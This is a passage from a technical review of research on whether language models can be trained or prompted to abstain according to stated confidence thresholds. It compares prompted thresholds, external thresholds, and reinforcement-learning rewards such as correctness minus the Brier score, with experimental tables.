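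The prompt worked well as measured by the share of wrong answers a model withheld minus the share of right answers it withheld. On PopQA, a question set with many obscure facts, Llama 3 8B scored 0.49 with the prompt and 0.28 with an external threshold on stated confidence that let through the same number of answers. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite also scored higher with the prompt (0.38 against 0.33), but GPT-5 mini scored slightly lower (0.44 against 0.48). In two of the three models, then, the decisions to answer or withhold used information that the stated confidence lacked.

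The models still didn't follow the announced points. These points give a threshold of (0.4 + 1)/(1 + 1) = 0.7, by the formula in the section on threshold scoring. But of the questions they chose to answer, GPT-5 mini got only 64% right, Gemini 68% and Llama 49%. Their average scores were therefore about 0.34, 0.37 and 0.21, all less than the 0.4 they would have earned by always abstaining.

The mismatch is obvious when the points are more extreme. The table shows how GPT-5 mini responded when Zong and colleagues multiplied one number at a time by 100. They used a version of the prompt that appears to leave out the principles.

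| Right / wrong / abstain | Best policy | Wrong answers withheld | Right answers given |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 / −1 / 0.4 | Answer above 70% | 48% | 90% |
| 100 / −1 / 0.4 | Answer above about 1% | 40% | 94% |
| 1 / −100 / 0.4 | Answer above about 99% | 47% | 91% |
| 1 / −1 / 40 | Never answer | 78% | 68% |

Multiplying the penalty for errors by 100 had no visible effect, while multiplying the reward for abstaining by 100 had a large one. Even then, the model did not maximize its score. It still gave most of its right answers, for 1 point each, when abstaining would have earned 40.

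Asking for a stated confidence also changed decisions about whether to answer. When Zong and colleagues removed that request from the full prompt, GPT-5 mini's coverage fell from 56% to 25%. An evaluator who collects a confidence and a decision in the same reply may therefore see different decisions from those the model would make if it weren't asked for its confidence.

### Putting the threshold outside the model

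To test an external threshold, Moon had each checkpoint answer every question. Moon then asked the checkpoint in a new conversation whether its answer was correct, and read the internal probability it gave to "True". These probabilities needed recalibrating, so Moon used questions with known answers to convert each value into the share of answers that were right, then applied the threshold to the result.

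The table compares this method with the models' own decisions when the prompt includes the extra line. Gains are relative to always abstaining, with 1 point for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and t for abstaining.

| Threshold | Coverage, own decisions | Coverage, external threshold | Gain, own decisions | Gain, external threshold | Gain if only right answers got through |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
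| 0.5 | 7% | 46% | 0.025 | 0.092 | 0.237 |
| 0.75 | 9% | 17% | 0.008 | 0.012 | 0.119 |
| 0.9 | 8% | 4% | −0.005 | 0.001 | 0.047 |

The external threshold was clearly better at t = 0.5, mainly because it released many more answers. At the stricter thresholds, neither method did much better than declining everything. An external threshold guarantees that coverage won't rise as t rises, but it doesn't guarantee a better score.

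The recalibration used questions from the same two datasets as the test, TriviaQA and PopQA. When Moon recalibrated on TriviaQA and tested on PopQA, the method released 29% of answers at t = 0.75 and scored below the always-abstain baseline and 0.071 below the models' own decisions. When recalibrated on PopQA and tested on TriviaQA, it abstained too often but still beat the models' own decisions by 0.104 at t = 0.5. A likely reason is that PopQA has more obscure questions, so a signal that corresponded to an 80% chance of being right on TriviaQA corresponded to a lower chance on PopQA.

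A company that uses an external threshold therefore needs labeled questions similar to those its customers ask. For the released OLMo 3 at t = 0.75, 100 labeled questions weren't enough to beat always abstaining, but 200 were. Without recalibration, the 12 checkpoints averaged a score of 0.65, compared with 0.75 for always abstaining.

This experiment supports external thresholds more than stated confidence, because the signal it used was an internal probability. Most of these checkpoints nearly always wrote confidence levels of 90% or higher, which makes those numbers a poor basis for any threshold.

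### Training the decision or the confidence

Moon also tried to teach the released OLMo 3 to follow thresholds. Its training examples showed the model answering at t = 0.5 and t = 0.9 only when the recalibrated probability was above the threshold. (These runs used example replies. The next section covers reinforcement learning.)

The model didn't learn a general rule. It answered 31% of questions at t = 0.5 but only 17% at the easier threshold of 0.3, which it hadn't seen in training. A version trained on four thresholds answered fewer questions as the threshold rose, from 64% at t = 0.3 to 27% at 0.5 and 5% at 0.75. It scored above the baseline at the unseen thresholds of 0.4 and 0.6, but not at 0.75.

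Both versions were sensitive to changes in the prompt. Adding "Keep your reply to a few words" before the question made them answer about 93% of questions at t = 0.75, which testing with only the training prompt would not have revealed.

Training the stated confidence instead improved the Brier score by about 0.30, averaged over three OLMo 3 models, because the original model had been extremely overconfident. This improvement had no practical benefit. Two of the three trained models stated 29% for nearly every answer, and an external threshold of 0.75 on that confidence withheld every answer.

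The same training worked better on Qwen2.5-7B, which learned to vary its confidence. At t = 0.75, an external threshold on that confidence scored 0.074 per question. The model's own decisions to answer or abstain scored −0.128, down from −0.054 before the training. Better stated confidence made the external threshold useful but did not improve the model's own decisions. This is the most direct test here of whether improving a model's stated confidence also improves its decisions, but it was one training run with 500 test questions and needs repeating.

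### Why the studies seem to disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from what each study measured. Kumaran and colleagues mainly asked whether confidence predicts abstention, and it does. Kalai and colleagues found that abstention rises with the threshold. Both results can hold even if a model doesn't consistently answer when its confidence is above t and abstain when it is below. GPT-4o responded to both its confidence and the threshold but was far too cautious. The four models in Kalai and colleagues' experiment responded to the threshold but weren't cautious enough.

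The prompt also matters. GPT-5 mini declined 44% of PopQA questions under Zong and colleagues' main prompt, but in RiskEval it kept answering most questions from Humanity's Last Exam even when wrong answers carried high penalties. Those questions were much harder for it, which should have led to more abstention, so the difference probably comes from the prompts. Zong and colleagues' prompt rewarded abstaining, while RiskEval's gave 0 points for abstaining and asked for a best answer.

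Models given the same instructions also differ in whether they abstain more when the threshold rises. Moon gave the four released small models the first 200 questions of SimpleQA Verified, a cleaned-up version of SimpleQA, using Kalai and colleagues' wording for the instructions. None abstained detectably more at t = 0.9 than at t = 0.75, whereas the four leading models did. Size or training could explain the difference, but Moon's experiment can't separate their effects.

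The newest model in these studies is Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, from March 2026, so they don't show whether a current leader such as Claude Fable 5.2 follows stated thresholds. The differences between the small and large models suggest that it might do better than the models tested.

### An experiment that would settle the question

Researchers could settle whether models act on the confidence they state by giving current models both tests on the same questions. Each model would first answer 1,000 factual questions of varied difficulty, with no option to abstain, and state its confidence in a second message. In new conversations, it would then choose whether to answer the same questions at thresholds of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. They would use several wordings and repeat each one, to separate real responses to the threshold from effects of wording and chance.

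Questions with a stated confidence between 50% and 90% are the most informative, because a model that acts on its stated confidence should answer all of them at t = 0.5 and none at t = 0.9. If 300 of the 1,000 questions fell in this range, the standard error of the share that switched from an answer to an abstention would be at most 3 percentage points, so even a weak response would be easy to detect.

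The researchers should also vary the information they give the model. They could add a passage that contains the answer to some questions and an irrelevant passage to others, then check whether stated confidence and decisions change together. This would test cause and effect without access to the model's internal activity, so it would work on commercial models too.

Finally, they would compare the model's own decisions to answer or abstain with those made by applying an external threshold to its stated confidence, after recalibrating that confidence on a different set of questions. If the external threshold scored higher at every t, developers should ask for probabilities, grade them with a proper scoring rule and let software decide whether to answer. If the model's own decisions scored higher, its stated confidence would lack useful information that only a threshold test could measure.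 One test could replace the other only if the two methods scored about the same and chose mostly the same questions to answer.

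## What training with each score has achieved

Either kind of score can be used to test a model or, through reinforcement learning, to train it. The model writes several replies to a question, a grader gives each reply a reward, and training makes high-reward replies more likely. Most of the experiments below use GRPO or a variant of it, which compares the replies in a group that all answer the same question. A reply's advantage is its reward minus the group's average. Standard GRPO then divides this number by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which can cancel the effect of an error penalty. Replies with a positive advantage become more likely, and those with a negative one less likely.

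### Training on stated probabilities

Correctness minus the Brier score rewards a model for giving the best available answer and stating its confidence honestly, as proved earlier. Damani and colleagues tested this reward on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. They trained one version on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, some with relevant passages missing, and another on 15,000 math problems. Each version reasoned, answered, wrote a short analysis of what might be wrong, and stated its confidence.

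The table compares training with this reward to training on correctness alone. It also includes an alternative that uses more compute, in which a second 7B model is trained to predict whether the first model's answers are right. The "Other tasks" figures are averages over five or six datasets that differ from the training data.

| Training | Accuracy | Brier score | Calibration error | Accuracy, other tasks | Brier score, other tasks | Calibration error, other tasks |
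| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (tested on HotpotQA) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| HotpotQA, correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA, correctness only, second model | 63.0% | 0.22 | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| HotpotQA, correctness − Brier score | 62.1% | 0.21 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| None (tested on math) | 56.1% | 0.40 | 0.39 | 47.8% | 0.46 | 0.45 |
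| Math, correctness only | 72.9% | 0.28 | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Math, correctness only, second model | 72.9% | 0.15 | 0.10 | 52.5% | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| Math, correctness − Brier score | 72.7% | 0.17 | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.28 | 0.25 |

Training on correctness alone made the model's stated confidence useless on HotpotQA. The model was wrong 37% of the time and had a Brier score of 0.37, exactly what it would get by always stating 100% confidence. The new reward lowered the Brier score to 0.21 and reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point. Most of the improvement came from removing overconfidence, since a model that was right 62.1% of the time and always stated 62.1% confidence would score 0.235. The rest came from giving right answers higher confidence than wrong ones, which the model did moderately well (AUROC 0.69).

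The results are weaker on unfamiliar tasks. A model that states 50% confidence in every answer has a Brier score of 0.25, whatever its accuracy. The version trained on HotpotQA did better than that on these tasks, but the version trained on math did worse.

The reward mattered more than the written analysis. When Damani and colleagues told the HotpotQA model to skip the analysis, its replies were less than half as long and its Brier score worsened only to 0.23. Adding an analysis to the model trained on correctness alone improved that model's score only from 0.37 to 0.35.

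They also tried to improve the analyses in math by first training the model on 500 examples written by a stronger model. This gave the best Brier scores of any math version, 0.14 on math and 0.24 on other tasks. But accuracy on other tasks fell to 43.8%, below the untrained model's 47.8%, possibly because the extra training made the model forget some of what it knew.

### The cost in accuracy

In *RL-ARC*, Lee and Lee (2026) later found a larger loss of accuracy. They trained three models with the same reward and with their own modified version of it. Accuracy in this table is for tasks similar to the training data.

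| Model and training data | Accuracy, correctness only | Accuracy, correctness − Brier | Accuracy, RL-ARC | Brier score on other tasks (same order) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B, math | 56.9% | 54.8% | 56.5% | 0.50, 0.28, 0.26 |
| Qwen3-8B, math | 66.6% | 66.0% | 66.1% | 0.47, 0.26, 0.23 |
| Llama-8B, math | 59.5% | 52.1% | 56.7% | 0.53, 0.30, 0.25 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA | 56.3% | 54.7% | 55.1% | 0.60, 0.27, 0.25 |

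Compared with training on correctness alone, training on correctness minus the Brier score lowered accuracy by 0.6 to 7.4 points on familiar tasks. On unfamiliar tasks it raised accuracy in three of the four cases, so the model did not lose ability in general. The best reply under this reward is also the most accurate one, which suggests that the loss comes from the training process, where the model has to learn both accuracy and calibration from one signal.

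RL-ARC adds a second number, the model's confidence c in its own reasoning. When the answer is right, RL-ARC subtracts u(q − c)² from the reward, which penalizes a gap between the two confidences. When the answer is wrong, it subtracts vc², which penalizes confidence in the faulty reasoning. The developer sets the weights u and v.

With both terms in place, the reward is no longer proper. Suppose u = v. Setting the derivatives of the expected reward to zero gives a best report of

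q = p/(1 + u p(1 − p)),

which is always below p when p is between 0 and 1. For the museum question (p = 0.6) with both weights at 0.5, the model should state about 54% instead of 60%. This understatement could help on unfamiliar tasks, where models tend to be overconfident, and Lee and Lee did find more answers at low and middling confidence.

But it can't be the whole explanation. Removing either term makes the reward proper again, and the version with only the wrong-answer term had the lowest calibration error on other tasks, at 0.15, compared with 0.16 for the full version and 0.20 for the original reward. The extra term probably changes how the model learns, even though it doesn't change the best answer confidence. Only Qwen3-8B clearly beat the 0.25 that comes from stating 50% every time.

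### Training with one fixed penalty

The simplest way to train abstention is to use a fixed penalty for wrong answers. *TruthRL* (2025) gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, which sets the confidence threshold for answering at 0.5. Within a group of replies, an abstention therefore has a larger advantage than a wrong answer, which isn't the case under plain accuracy. In *TruthRL*'s experiments, abstention rose during training on one group of questions but fell on another.

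Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, trained a separate model for each penalty. In their main test outside logic puzzles, they trained Qwen3.5-4B on hard competition math. The last two columns give the score per question at that row's penalty, first for the model trained with that penalty and then for the model trained with none.

| Penalty L | Threshold | Right | Abstained | Wrong | Score | Score of the L = 0 model |
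| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 88.5% | 0.1% | 11.4% | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 87.6% | 6.1% | 6.3% | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 85.8% | 8.2% | 6.1% | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 81.8% | 13.0% | 5.2% | 0.56 | 0.31 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 62.9% | 34.4% | 2.8% | 0.35 | −0.26 |

A penalty of 1 nearly halved the errors and lowered the share of right answers by less than one percentage point. The model mostly declined problems it was likely to get wrong. The L = 0 model solved only 34% of the problems that the L = 1 model usually declined, compared with 88% of all problems. These figures may be slightly too favorable, because Mohamadi and colleagues used the same problems to choose which checkpoint to report.

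The method also worked for medical knowledge, which depends less on reasoning. Three versions of a 1.7B model, trained with penalties of 1, 2 and 5, answered 54%, 21% and 7% of the questions in MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions. They got 59%, 76% and 87% of those answers right, each above its threshold. Results were similar on a second medical test with much longer questions. All of these models scored above the always-abstain baseline. The leading models in the previous section, guided only by a prompt, failed to do so at strict thresholds.

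Very high penalties are harder to train with. The L = 10 medical model abstained on nearly every question, which was reasonable because none of the medical models was more than 87% accurate on the questions it answered. But on logic puzzles, a model trained with L = 20 also abstained on every question, even though the L = 10 puzzle model would have earned 0.56 per question at that penalty. The L = 10 puzzle model abstained on 97% of the easy puzzles partway through training and only 10% by the end, so a developer who stopped early would have thought that training had failed.

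### Separate models compared with one stated confidence

Mohamadi and colleagues also trained a model on correctness minus the Brier score and applied an external threshold to its stated confidence. Their study is one of the few that compare the two approaches on the same model and data.

| Penalty L | Score, stated confidence with external threshold | Score, separate model | Coverage, stated confidence | Coverage, separate model |
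| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 95% | 94% |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.74 | 87% | 92% |
| 5 | 0.52 | 0.56 | 87% | 87% |
| 10 | 0.17 | 0.35 | 45% | 66% |

The separate models scored higher at every penalty above 0, by a large margin at L = 10. Part of that margin arose because the other model's stated confidence was slightly too low. Raising its cutoff from 0.83 to 0.91 withheld about 41 more answers per 100 questions, and about 38 of those were right. That is 92%, just enough to justify answering. Keeping the cutoff at 0.83 would have raised its score at L = 10 to about 0.23, so recalibration would have recovered about a third of the gap.

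The comparison also uses five training runs for the threshold approach and one for the probability approach. Mohamadi and colleagues point out that the two methods would make identical decisions if the confidence were perfectly calibrated and the answers were the same. They suggest that direct training does better in practice because the model doesn't have to learn an exact probability first. That is plausible at strict thresholds, where a small error in confidence can make the model withhold many good answers.

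A system can also combine the models by asking the strictest first and passing a question to a more lenient one only when the stricter one abstains. On the math problems, this got 90.0% right with an average of 1.6 replies per question, compared with 91.1% for taking the most common of 16 replies from the L = 0 model.

### One model for every stated threshold

Training a separate model for each penalty defeats much of the purpose of stating the threshold, which was to let one model serve users with different needs. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* tried to train a single model, Qwen3-4B, for different thresholds by drawing a random threshold for each math problem, stating it in the prompt and applying the matching penalty.

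A model trained on many thresholds at once did not learn to adjust to them and declined about as often at each one. Even at t = 0, where wrong answers carry no penalty, it declined too many problems and often did worse than a model trained on correctness alone. The researchers attributed this to noise from training on so many thresholds.

They had more success when they had the model state its confidence and trained it on the correctness-minus-Brier reward. On BeyondAIME, a set of hard math problems, they compared the ratio of right to wrong answers across all thresholds with the ratio when the model answered everything. The logarithm of the improvement was 0.806 for their small model and 0.207 for GPT-5. If these are natural logarithms, filtering by confidence improved the ratio 2.2-fold for the small model and 1.2-fold for GPT-5. This measures how well a model filters out its own errors,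 not how many problems it solves.

On SimpleQA, which was unlike anything the small model had been trained on, its calibration error was similar to that of Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. A model can have a low calibration error even if it gets few answers right, so this result doesn't imply similar accuracy.

The researchers also took confidence estimates from the critic, a second network that some training algorithms use to predict the reward. The critic learns by minimizing its squared error, which is very similar to the Brier score. Its estimates were good without any change to the reward.

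Mohamadi and colleagues had a slightly better result with stated penalties. Their single model abstained only 8 percentage points more often as the penalty rose from 0 to 10, compared with 34 points across the separate models. A model trained with a fixed penalty of 3.6, the average of the stated ones, did slightly better overall than the single model. The single model had apparently learned to behave as if the penalty were always near the average.

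### How the size of the penalty disappears

*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traced the first of these failures to GRPO's division by the standard deviation. For example, suppose that in a group of four replies, three abstain and one answers. The abstentions earn 0, and the answer earns 1 if right and −L if wrong.

At t = 0.9, L is 9. If the answer is wrong, the group's average reward is −2.25, so the answer's advantage is −9 + 2.25 = −6.75. At t = 0.5, the advantage would be only −0.75. But the standard deviation of the rewards is also nine times as large at t = 0.9 (3.90 instead of 0.43), so dividing each advantage by its standard deviation gives −1.73 in both cases.

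| Threshold | Divided by standard deviation? | Advantage if right | Advantage if wrong | Break-even p |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | No | 0.75 | −0.75 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | No | 0.75 | −6.75 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | Yes | 1.73 | −1.73 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | Yes | 1.73 | −1.73 | 0.5 |

The last column is the probability of being right at which the answer's average advantage is zero. Without the division, it correctly equals the stated threshold. With the division, it is 0.5 in both cases, so groups like this one train the model to use 0.5 whatever threshold is stated. *TruthRL* may have been able to use GRPO successfully because its threshold was already 0.5.

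The same thing happens in any group with exactly two different rewards, because after the division the advantages depend only on how many replies earned each reward. If all the replies earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. A group that contains a right answer, a wrong answer and an abstention keeps some information about the penalty, but He and colleagues found that such groups were rare and became rarer during training.

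This problem is smaller when the model states its confidence. Two right answers with different confidences earn different rewards, so a group usually contains more than two reward values. Damani and colleagues also removed the division in their experiments.

### Making the threshold matter

The first fix is to stop dividing by the standard deviation. A wrong answer then loses 9 points at t = 0.9 but only 0.11 at t = 0.1, so a few errors at strict thresholds can dominate training and make it unstable.

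He and colleagues therefore multiplied all three rewards by (1 − t)ᵇ and raised b steadily from 0 to 1 during training. At b = 0, this is the error-penalty scale. At b = 1, a right answer earns 1 − t, a wrong one loses t and abstaining earns 0. An ideal model makes the same choices on both scales, as shown earlier, but the model in training did not. When b stayed at 1, it abstained about equally often at every threshold. When b stayed at 0, it learned to distinguish the thresholds, but its abstention rate fluctuated sharply.

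Two checks support the diagnosis. Restoring the division made the model insensitive to the threshold again, and doubling the group from 8 to 16 replies while keeping the division didn't help.

With both fixes, raising the stated threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased Qwen3-4B's abstention rate across eight benchmarks from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on answered questions from about 68% to 81%. On difficult math problems, the model even responded to threshold changes of 0.01, and to thresholds of up to 0.95, although training had used thresholds only up to 0.9.

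An average accuracy of 81% is still well short of the 90% target, and the model did much worse in some cases. On SimpleQA Verified, its accuracy was below the stated threshold by an average of 0.38, compared with 0.45 if every answer had been wrong. The training data consisted of math problems and questions with supporting passages, so the model may never have learned to judge how well it remembers obscure facts.

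He and colleagues then compared this method with one that uses correctness minus the Brier score as the reward and applies an external threshold. The table shows the average score over ten thresholds from 0 to 0.9, on the b = 1 scale. This measure is fair to both methods because the score averaged over all thresholds is equivalent to the correctness-minus-Brier reward.

| Model and weighting | Correctness only | Correctness − Brier, external threshold | Stated threshold |
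| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4B, each question equal | 0.167 | 0.235 | 0.214 |
| 4B, each benchmark equal | 0.072 | 0.173 | 0.153 |
| 30B, each question equal | 0.195 | 0.236 | 0.261 |
| 30B, each benchmark equal | 0.088 | 0.146 | 0.188 |

Training with stated probabilities worked better for the smaller model, while training with stated thresholds worked better for the larger one. The advantage of thresholds with the larger model came almost entirely from factual questions. On math and science, the two methods were nearly equal, with stated probabilities slightly ahead on most benchmarks. Neither reward reduced accuracy by more than about one percentage point when the model had to answer every question.

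Stated thresholds do better by a wider margin on a second measure, but for a questionable reason. With the 4B model, the average shortfall from the target was 0.013 for stated thresholds and 0.090 for stated probabilities. He and colleagues count accuracy as zero when a model answers nothing, so declining every question at t = 0.9 adds 0.9/10 = 0.09 to the average, which is the figure reported for stated probabilities. The model probably never stated a confidence as high as 90%. On easy questions that is a fault, but it is excessive caution that is being scored as overconfidence.

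### Training the model or training a filter

A developer can also leave the answering model unchanged and train a filter to decide which answers to release. Terven and colleagues compared this with training the answering model, using Qwen3-14B. They trained four versions of the model to answer or abstain at thresholds of 0.6, 0.75 and 0.9, with three runs each. All four versions learned from the threshold score, but the reward for one always used 0.75, regardless of the threshold in the prompt.

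With both filters, the original model answered every question. The simpler filter used the model's internal probability that its answer was true, recalibrated on 500 questions. The other, a learned selector, was a separate copy of the model, trained with the log score on 8,000 example answers to judge each answer. The table shows average results at thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85, which the training hadn't used. Scores are again on the b = 1 scale.

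| Method | TriviaQA score | TriviaQA coverage | TriviaQA answers wrong | NQ-Open score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original model, threshold in prompt | −0.141 | 79.4% | 42.9% | −0.279 |
| Best version trained to abstain | 0.009 | 27.6% | 22.1% | −0.023 |
| Recalibrated filter | 0.024 | 20.2% | 23.0% | −0.031 |
| Learned selector | 0.042 | 30.9% | 14.5% | −0.012 |

The learned selector answered more TriviaQA questions than the simpler filter, made fewer errors, and improved on it in all three runs. Training the selector took about 38 minutes, compared with two hours for each run that trained the model to abstain. On NQ-Open, a different set of factual questions, every method scored below the always-abstain baseline. All the filters had been recalibrated on TriviaQA, so this is another case where confidence didn't transfer to new questions.

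This is good evidence for combining a proper score with an external threshold, but it isn't a fair test of the two scores, because the selector learned from 2,000 questions and the abstaining models from 504. Results also varied a lot between the runs that trained abstention. Matching the reward to the stated threshold, instead of always using 0.75, improved the score by 0.075 in one run and worsened it by 0.019 in another. The comparison by He and colleagues used single runs, so variation of that size could go undetected, and it is larger than the gaps between their two methods.

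### Whether the score or the optimizer is at fault

The insensitivity to stated thresholds seems to come mainly from the optimizer, the algorithm that turns rewards into changes in the model. He and colleagues changed how the optimizer used the rewards, without changing which decisions were best, and the model began to respond to the thresholds. The separate models trained by Mohamadi and colleagues also show that an error penalty can produce sensible abstention. By contrast, the deliberate errors that appear when a model trains on the Brier score alone come from the score itself, which rewards them.

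However, the division can't explain every failure. Neither Mohamadi and colleagues nor Terven and colleagues used it, and their models still responded only weakly to the threshold. Terven and colleagues used the b = 1 scale throughout, a scale that also failed in the later experiments. They point out another problem with this scale: if every reply in a group is an answer, raising t lowers all the rewards by the same amount, and subtracting the average removes the change. The model must sometimes abstain to learn that abstaining is better.

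This could also have limited the one model that Mohamadi and colleagues trained on math. Because that model solved 88% of the problems without a penalty, many groups would have contained only right answers. Training on harder problems would show whether this was the reason.

The poor results on unfamiliar factual questions have a different cause. They occur with both scores, and with filters as well as trained models. A better optimizer wouldn't fix them if the model has no reliable signal of what it knows about a new subject.

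The missing experiment would train one base model in four ways, using the same questions and computing time:

- correctness minus the Brier score, with a recalibrated external threshold
- one model with stated thresholds, using the fixes above
- a separate model for each threshold
- correctness only, with a learned selector

Each method would need at least five runs, because single runs vary too much. The training data should include factual questions, and the tests should cover subjects left out of training, at thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. The model should also be larger than 30B, the largest size in these experiments, because the ranking of the two main methods reversed between 4B and 30B.
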